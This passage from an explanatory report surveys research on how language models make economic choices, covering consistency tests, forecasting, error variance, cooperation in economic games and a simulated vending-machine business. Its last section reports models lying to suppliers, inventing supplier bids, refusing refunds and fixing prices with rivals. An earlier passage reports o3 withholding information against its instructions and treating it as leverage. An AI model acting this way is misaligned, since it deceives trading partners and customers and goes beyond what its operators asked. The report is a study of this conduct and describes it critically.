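| Money for oneself or another person | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four cases. When the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the model's scores fell sharply. In the money-sharing task, it now tended to take more of whichever good had become more expensive. Its scores also fell when it had to choose from a list of 11 options. Both changes also reduced people's consistency, but by less.

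Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on the midpoint when a format is unfamiliar, because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in its training text. If so, the near-perfect scores measured how the model handled one familiar question format.

### How newer models choose

Models newer than GPT-3.5 show the same mixture of strong logic and sensitivity to presentation. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4, to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. Every model scored a perfect 1.000 on preferring an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Most also scored nearly perfectly on avoiding cycles in their rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.857.

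The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. Someone who is twice as likely to order soup as salad should still favour soup two to one after the waiter mentions a third dish that is worse than both. On a scale where 1 means a clearly inferior third option doesn't change the odds between the other two, Gemma 4 scored 0.122 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.503. Most models also strongly favoured one label over the other when the two investments were identical.

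These failures are less serious than the scores make them seem. Choosing the wrong label does no harm when the investments are the same, and Buchanan and Foster found that a model's ranking of different investments stayed fairly stable even when the strength of its preference varied. The instability changes a decision only when two options are nearly equal. They also made each model reply with a single token, which left it no room to reason, and they tested no people.

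*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models against four standard axioms of rational choice and found that they obeyed the axioms more often when they could reason before answering. It also examined a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely and found that it came very close to maximising expected value. A chooser who maximises expected value would take a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars over a certain 5 dollars, because the gamble is worth 10 dollars on average. Qwen3-4B switched from the safe option to the gamble close to the point where their expected values were equal.

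A few words in the prompt could override this. When the researchers told the model to feel fear, it refused almost every gamble, however favourable, and when they told it to feel anger, it accepted some that lost money on average. Fear makes people more cautious too, but rarely to this extent. The prompts only modestly reduced the model's compliance with the axioms, because always refusing to gamble is consistent. An investor who relied only on a consistency score could therefore miss the most important change, which was in how much risk the model would take. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more responsive to emotional prompts, which is a risk wherever an outsider can insert text into what an agent reads.

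Consistency is harder still when a model has to estimate how much someone else values each option, as a shopping agent must. Suppose it estimates that a traveller would pay 300 pounds for one flight and 250 for another. It should then also estimate that 50 pounds would compensate the traveller for swapping the better flight for the worse one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models this way on flights, apartments and hotels. They found large and persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce, so an agent's choice of flight may depend on which of two equivalent questions its designers asked.

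On other questions, models are more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares answers to questions about values before and after rewording. People's answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time, one model's about 90 per cent, and eight other models' 100 per cent. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answers to a survey question about interest in politics, the share choosing the first category changed by about 4 percentage points among people and by more than 10 for a Mistral model. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family barely changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise finds that, across the wider literature, results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

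Games also test reasoning about other players. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games. One was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks losing a bargain. The models came close to the theoretical answers in this and other competitive games. Models from different companies played these games in much the same way, but they differed greatly in how much they cooperated.

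Moral choices are the clearest case in which models exaggerate a human bias. Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Affonso cites experiments in which this bias measured 45 percentage points in language models and 5 in people, and in which training on human approval had strengthened the models' biases. Some philosophers argue that doing harm is morally different from allowing it, so a small bias may not be a mistake. A 40-point gap is harder to explain as better moral judgement, and a model that strongly favours inaction could do serious harm when advising a hospital or an emergency service.

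Human reasoning is patchy too. In one example from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both people and models know that soup gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but both do badly when the soup is on the table and the right answer is that it gets colder. The paper also found that changing one word could make both groups more accurate or less, and that people who got a problem wrong once were much more likely to get it wrong again. These similarities undermine the idea of a sharp line between human understanding and mechanical imitation. They also mean that a model can inherit a human weakness instead of correcting it.

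### Beliefs, forecasts and guesses

Rational choice also depends on beliefs. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses a standard definition in which a rational agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy people. Of 10,000 patients, 90 sick people and 891 healthy ones test positive, so a patient who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. Many people would guess about 90 per cent. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models misapplied the rule, and that they improved greatly after training on the predictions of a program that applied it correctly.

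A set of probabilities can also contradict itself. A model might give rain tomorrow a 60 per cent chance and a dry day 50 per cent. If it bets at its own odds, it will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains, and 50 pence for one that pays a pound if it doesn't. It spends £1.10 and collects £1 whatever the weather. Gamblers call a guaranteed loss like this a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when the forecasts obey the laws of probability.

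Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) used this idea to check models' forecasts of logically related events, and found substantial contradictions even in models that reasoned at length. The more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on how events turned out, and it contradicted itself less often, even though nobody had trained it to avoid contradictions.

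But consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy. A forecaster in a desert who predicts a 90 per cent chance of rain and a 10 per cent chance of a dry day every day is consistent but almost always wrong. To learn whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, researchers have to wait to see what happens or ask about facts they can look up.

Ordinary scoring can also reward a model for guessing instead of answering "I don't know". In a hypothetical 100-question test, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Two models can each answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets 10 right and scores 70. A buyer who compared only the scores would choose the second model, even though it gave 30 wrong answers.

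A penalty changes this. If each wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays on average only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75 per cent sure. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong quiz answer. Penalties matter in training too, because rewarding only correct answers does not teach a model when to withhold an answer. A more capable model will need to guess on fewer questions, but capability alone does not make it indicate which answers are guesses.

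### Getting simple things right every time

An average score can also hide how often a model fails at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, so the test can show whether a model handles a slightly changed question as well as a repeated one.

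The researchers put each question to each model six times to estimate how often the model would get everything right. Suppose a family has four questions, and a model answers three of them correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times out of six. Its accuracy on the family is about 96 per cent. But if we pick four of its six answers to each question at random, the chance that all 16 are right is only one in three, because only 5 of the 15 possible selections for the fourth question leave out the wrong answer.

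The top five of the 18 models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on single answers. When all 16 answers in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best of them reached 92.4 per cent. The weakest models' scores fell much further. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved vision, and additional reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on every attempt, and failures scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of the families. A company could find those weak spots and keep people in charge of them. A small chance of failure spread evenly over every task would be harder to protect against.

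The comparison with people is less clear than the title suggests. Four people tried each original question, and 90.8 per cent of their answers were right, which is below the single-answer scores of the best models. But nobody was asked to answer 16 times, so we don't know how far human scores would fall under the same rule. The choice of questions also tilted the test against the models and in favour of people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from the spring and summer of 2026 had got wrong, and discarded those that fewer than three of the four people solved. The test shows that models able to do advanced mathematics still make mistakes on easy tasks, but it can't establish how often they would do so in a typical day's work.

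### Random errors and systematic ones

Two models can be wrong equally often and still need different safeguards, depending on how consistent their errors are. Someone who notices that a clock is always ten minutes fast can easily correct for it, but they can't trust any single reading from a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, even if it is right on average.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this distinction to language models. They divide a model's error into two parts:

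error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10, a model that replies 13 every time has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that replies 7, 10 and 13 in three tries has no bias and a variance of 6. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

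The question is what kind of failure to expect from powerful AI. Its errors would be mostly bias if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, and mostly variance if it stumbled unpredictably. In the second case, its failures would look more like industrial accidents than a plot.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because hard questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but still more incoherent.

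Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that works step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

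A model can improve even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 1 of each. Variance rises from 20 to 50 per cent of the error, but the total error falls from 10 to 2, and the variance itself halves. The total matters more in deciding whether to use the larger model, while the share matters mainly for choosing safeguards.

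The study is also weaker evidence about wrong goals than its framing implies. Its main measurements needed tasks with a known right answer, such as passing a set of software tests, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training for those tasks broadly rewarded what developers intended. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue the mistaken target more accurately. An agent with a bad aim might also vary its methods between attempts, and so score as incoherent on a test that compares only its actions. The models date from 2025 and their successors can handle far longer tasks, so the trend needs measuring again.

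A well-known way to reduce variance is to ask the same question several times and combine the answers. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Telling models to reason for longer helped slightly in most cases. Averaging works for a diagnosis or a forecast, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting files.

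Combining answers also works only if the errors are independent. If five advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 94 per cent of the time if they err independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of larger models increasingly coincide, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found remarkably similar mistakes across the models it tested. A hospital that asked five leading models for a diagnosis might therefore gain much less accuracy than it would from five independent opinions.

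## Do today's models share more than people do in economic games?

Accurate beliefs and consistent choices don't show how a model treats other people when their interests conflict with its own or its user's. Economists study such conflicts with simple games, which people usually play for real money. Researchers now have language models play the same games, nearly always for imaginary money or points.

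### Four games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing, so researchers use the gift to measure altruism. People give about 28 per cent on average.

In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. A generous offer is harder to interpret here, because the proposer may be fair-minded or just afraid of a refusal. The second player's choice shows whether they will give up money to punish unfairness. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that people offer around 40 per cent of the money on average and often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

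In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. In one version, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. Each ends with 200 if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300. Each player does better by keeping, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both keep than if both give. A game with this structure is called a social dilemma. When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperating can also be in a player's own interest, because each can reward or punish the other later.

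The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players each have 100 points, which they can put into a shared pool. The pool doubles, and all four players receive an equal share, including any who gave nothing.

| Players who give | Each giver ends with | Each player who keeps ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 200 | – |
| Three | 150 | 250 |
| Two | 100 | 200 |
| One | 50 | 150 |
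| None | – | 100 |

A player who switches from giving to keeping always gains 50 points and costs each of the other three 50. The lone free-rider with 250 points comes close to greed in the ordinary sense, because the extra points come at the others' expense. In general, a player's payoff is

*e* − *c* + *m* × *C* / *n*

where *e* is what the player starts with, *c* is what the player contributes, *C* is the group's total contribution, *m* is the multiplier and *n* is the number of players. The dilemma exists whenever *m* is more than 1 but less than *n*. Reviews of human experiments that Affonso cites put average contributions at about 38 per cent, and cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma at about 37 per cent.

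### The first results

Early language models often looked more generous than people. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and they were especially forgiving of opponents that defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 behaved more like a human player and exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated.

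These models are now outdated, and even at the time it was unclear whether they cooperated out of kindness or because they played badly. Their instructions were to get as many points as possible in the long run. Against an opponent who plays at random, the way to do that is to defect every time, because the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's.

### What reasoning does to cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether thinking longer makes a model less generous. Its title comes from a 2012 study in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who took their time, though later experiments on people have had mixed results.

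The first experiment tested GPT-4o in the four-player game in the table above, with 100 trials in each condition. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it contributed in 96 per cent of trials. When the prompt made it write out reasoning steps first, contributions had dropped steeply once it was asked for five or six steps, and at 15 steps it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. Making it review its first answer before giving a final one lowered cooperation by about 58 per cent.

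The researchers then compared five pairs of models, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't in each pair. The table shows the average percentage given in the dictator game and the percentage of trials in which the model cooperated in the other two games. Each cell lists the model without reasoning first.

| Models | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
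| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |
| People, in other experiments | 28 | 37 | 38 |

The reasoning model gave less in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the most informative because each is the same model with thinking switched on and off, whereas the other pairs may also differ in training. Thinking eliminated Qwen's cooperation in both dilemmas but barely changed Claude's.

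The human experiments had different rules, so only large gaps in the bottom row mean much. Still, four of the five reasoning models gave about as much as people or more in the dictator game, while four of the five cooperated less than people in both dilemmas. A reasoning model may share readily when dividing money but refuse to contribute when it could benefit from others' contributions.

Three more games tested whether models would give up points to punish unfairness. In one, the model saw one player take 30 points from another, who lost 50. The model could then give up some of its own points to take 30 from the offender. GPT-4o punished the offender in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in either dilemma, did so every time. A purely selfish player would never do that, so "selfish" does not describe R1's choices well.

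Some of the apparent generosity may come from the order of the options. Cooperating was always option A in both dilemmas, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that future studies should randomise the order in case models favour certain positions. If a model that answers instantly tends to pick the first option, some of its "spontaneous giving" is only that tendency, which reasoning corrects. Order can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 chose option B in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, and giving also fell with reasoning in the dictator game, where the model named an amount instead of choosing a letter.

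The last experiment put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. A group could gain at most 4,000 points beyond its starting points. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents at first earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less, while the o1 agents contributed slightly more, and cooperation in groups with two of each fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50. A company choosing an agent might well pick o1 after watching the early rounds, even though every company would do worse if they all chose it.

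### When players can punish free-riders

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in a more complex version of the game. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6. They also chose between two groups. Members of one group received 20 extra tokens that they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other, while members of the other could do neither. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the agent being punished.

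The game copies an experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without extended reasoning, averaged 18.7 and never free-rode (contributed five tokens or fewer). OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 and free-rode 69 per cent of the time. Its stated reason in one round was that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The other three models without extended reasoning never free-rode either, but they contributed between 13.7 and 14.9 tokens, less than people did.

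The results for o3-mini do not fit the paper's title. As its reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Free-riding went from 7 per cent to none and then to 30 per cent, so at high effort some agents contributed a great deal and others almost nothing. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each because of cost, so both results are uncertain.

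People enforced cooperation with 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A group that relies on rewards works well when its members want to cooperate but has little protection against a determined free-rider.

### Newer models differ from each other more than from people

By 2026, researchers had found no single answer that held for all AI models. Affonso tested 25 models and found that they played competitive games in much the same way, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperated 37 per cent of the time, near the middle of that range, but they played one-round games, while the models mostly played ten rounds.

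The company that made a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. Anthropic's four largest models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, and its two smaller ones about 40 per cent. Cooperation rose from 8 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. A business that replaced one version with the next could therefore get a model that negotiates very differently.

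The largest models played only once in each condition and only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other. This makes exact comparisons between them unreliable, but it can't explain the gap between the least and most cooperative models. After a partner cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus's generosity was conditional, since it cooperated less than 5 per cent of the time after a partner defected.

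The final round helps to separate cooperation meant to avoid retaliation from cooperation for other reasons. Since nobody can retaliate afterwards, a player interested only in points should defect. Both players can foresee this, so the same reasoning applies to the second-last round and to every round before it. People do not follow this reasoning all the way, but only about 10 to 20 per cent still cooperate in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate began at 87 per cent, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten, as it would for a player who cooperated only to protect future points.

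de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, give a reason not to treat such patterns as fixed traits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Overall cooperation was nearly the same in all three models, at 57, 52 and 54 per cent. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner also had a good reputation, a clear contrast with the zero that Affonso recorded for Gemini 3 Pro.

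All three are reasoning models, and they cooperated 91 per cent of the time on average with generous partners, against 18 per cent with exploitative ones. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning makes models uncooperative. A calculating player has more reason to cooperate in a long game than in a single round, but o1 cooperated only about 20 per cent of the time across ten rounds in Li and Shirado's groups, so differences between models also matter.

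de Melo and colleagues also tried a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated every time. Three older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did so only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. When an older model defected, then, it was not necessarily putting itself first, since it sometimes defected at its own expense.

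Polachek and colleagues compared ten models with villagers in north-east India who had played the ultimatum game for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Four models consistently offered a larger share than the villagers did and two a smaller one, while the other four varied with the amount at stake. The villagers offered smaller shares as the sums grew, but only one of the ten models steadily did the same.

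Five of the models did not consistently offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, even though the other player can refuse only in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the difference. These models mostly gave more in the dictator game, which a belief in equal splits would not explain, because a player with that belief would make the same offer in both games. The original instructions were also worded to encourage low offers, which may have affected people and models differently.

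### When helping costs nothing

In all of these games, a player can defend keeping points as good play. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used a task in which withholding information could not be defended that way. Ten agents running on the same model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces held by others to complete their tasks. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

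A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65 per cent, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. Across the eight models tested, general ability had almost no correlation with the number of tasks completed (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. The gap between o3 and o3-mini does not show that cooperation generally falls as ability rises.

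To test whether groups failed because their agents would not help or because they could not organise the work, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum when software answered every request and o3 only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks, but 15 per cent when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. o3's private notes also suggested that its agents were unwilling to help. About 39 per cent of them contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one o3 described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such plans.

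The automated test measures more than willingness, though. In ordinary runs, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests, yet its group's output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum when software made the requests. The stream of automatic requests must have changed its behaviour in some other way, and may have affected o3 too.

Paying agents a small bonus for each piece they shared, worth a tenth of a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Explaining the best procedure raised output by 83 per cent. An agent that cared only about the group's revenue would not need the bonus, so the bonus's effect suggests that o3 gave weight to its own total despite its instructions. This makes the study better evidence of uncooperative behaviour than any of the standard dilemmas.

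### How much the games reveal

A model can't spend the points it wins in these games. When a villager gives away 8,000 rupees, the family has less to live on, but a model that types the same number loses nothing. Its choices are therefore no evidence that it would make a sacrifice or that it is greedy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against reading intent or moral reasoning into their results. A model's choices could still predict how it will act when someone else's money is at stake, if they stay stable across settings.

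Today's models often do not share more than people do in economic games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in several of these games. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points.

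Larger models are also sensitive to the version of the game. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 per cent on average, which is about as much as people give. In the version that Polachek and colleagues used, it almost always gave nothing.

Averages can also hide how much the models differ from people. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, human groups typically cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. Of Bin Tareaf's twelve models, ten cooperated at least 73 per cent of the time and two hardly ever did. In the public goods game, people tend to start by contributing about half and then give less as others contribute less than expected. Eight of eleven models also started near half, but only one of the eleven gave less over time, and seven gave more. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) similarly found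 that several open models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time when partners changed between rounds, which is a good reason for caution. People averaged 28.5 per cent in the same setting.

The games and their usual results also appear in textbooks and research papers, so a model may be repeating what it has read. To test this, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that refusing an offer earned the responder 40 points out of 100. A player trying to maximize points should then refuse any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a threshold close to the one people use in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. The only model with its threshold at 40 was also the only one trained to reason.

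That result affects how we should interpret the studies of reasoning, because cooperation is weak evidence of a model's values if the model misunderstands the payoffs. Reasoning models seem to understand the games better, as the harmony game also suggested, so their choices, including the uncooperative ones, are better evidence of their values.

Some evidence suggests that a model's giving reflects more than a memorised answer to each game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, which by default gave 46 per cent in the dictator game. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one word, describing the decision-maker as either generous or selfish. The model gave 49 per cent with the generous version and 22 per cent with the selfish one. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a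 model's internal activity into simpler components, to find the roughly 2,000 components that differed most between the two versions.

When the researchers kept the selfish prompt but replaced those components' activity with the activity recorded under the generous one, the model gave more, and the reverse swap made it give less. They also combined the components into a single adjustment and applied it in other games. In one, an investor sends money that grows on the way to a partner, who decides how much to return. The model normally sent 16 per cent, but it sent 43 per cent when adjusted towards generosity and 3 per cent when adjusted the other way. The same adjustment hardly affected its answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't simply making every number larger.

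Llama-3.1-8B therefore has some general tendency to share across several games. The tendency is easy to override, since a single word in the prompt more than halved what the model gave. Zhang and colleagues also found that most components linked to fairness were active in tasks requiring several steps of thought, while those linked to self-interest were active in both quick and slow tasks. If larger models are built the same way, deliberation isn't inherently selfish, and its effect depends on which considerations it brings in.

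A model that defects may also have understood its task correctly. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that defection can be the best choice even in a repeated game, especially when a player knows how many rounds there are and expects the other to cooperate regardless. Keeping the pot in poker isn't considered greedy, and a model given a table of points and no other goal may reasonably assume that it is supposed to score them.

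Cooperation also isn't always good for everyone. Two firms that agree to keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. When an agent works for someone else, the money it shares isn't its own. A model that gave away half of its client's savings in a negotiation would score well on altruism but serve its client badly. Simulated businesses and teams of agents with real assignments are closer than these games to the work people will want models to do.

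### How people judge a selfish split by a model

People may also judge a model by a different standard than they judge a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, surveyed 2,658 people in two experiments. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated every whole-pound split of £10 in the dictator game. Half rated the splits as a person's choice, and half rated them as the choice of a language model to which the person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so the study measured what people thought others would approve of.

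Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when a model made them, and the difference was larger for splits that favoured the model's user. On a scale from −1 to 1, giving away £4 and keeping £6 scored 0.21 lower for a model than for a person. Even the equal split scored 0.20 lower, so people probably disapproved partly of delegating the decision, whatever the split.

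The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States about refusing offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate to refuse a selfish offer from a model as from a person, and they did not object to a model refusing an offer on someone's behalf. The harsher standard for selfish splits by models thus appeared only when the other player could not refuse. Many decisions that institutions might delegate to AI, such as setting a benefit payment or dividing a budget, also leave the people affected unable to refuse, so a model as generous as the official it replaced could still meet more disapproval.

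## How do AI agents behave when bad conduct pays?

An economic game lists the player's options, so keeping everything is allowed by the rules. An employer who asks an agent for profit, by contrast, rarely spells out how to make it, and the agent may find that lying to a supplier or refusing refunds brings in more than honest trading. Long tasks with a profit target therefore test whether a model will gain at other people's expense in ways nobody asked for.

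Who gains also matters. A model that resists being replaced seems to act for itself, while one that cheats a supplier makes money for its owner. A model that refuses every refund in the last week of a test may help only its score, because a real owner would lose those customers later.

### A year of running a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and answers complaints, including demands for refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

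The table gives average results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The details about Opus 5's supplier bids and refunds come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
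| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that called for refunds, fixed prices with rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had just refused. The rival matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last distributor's prices.

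Refusing refunds is a simpler tactic. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successes at the end of its year because this had saved hundreds of dollars.

The best result still came from a model that never lied. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported a post by OpenAI's chief executive saying that GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics in April. So a model can do well on this test without cheating. Cheating can still help, since the false soda price got Opus 5.5 a discount, and GPT-6 Astra may simply be better at business.

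A comparison of two Claude versions also leaves it unclear whether honesty lowers earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 no longer lied about refunds, avoided most of the other misconduct of earlier versions, and earned less. But at its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often. Forgetfulness might therefore explain the lower earnings just as well as honesty does.

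### Price agreements between rivals

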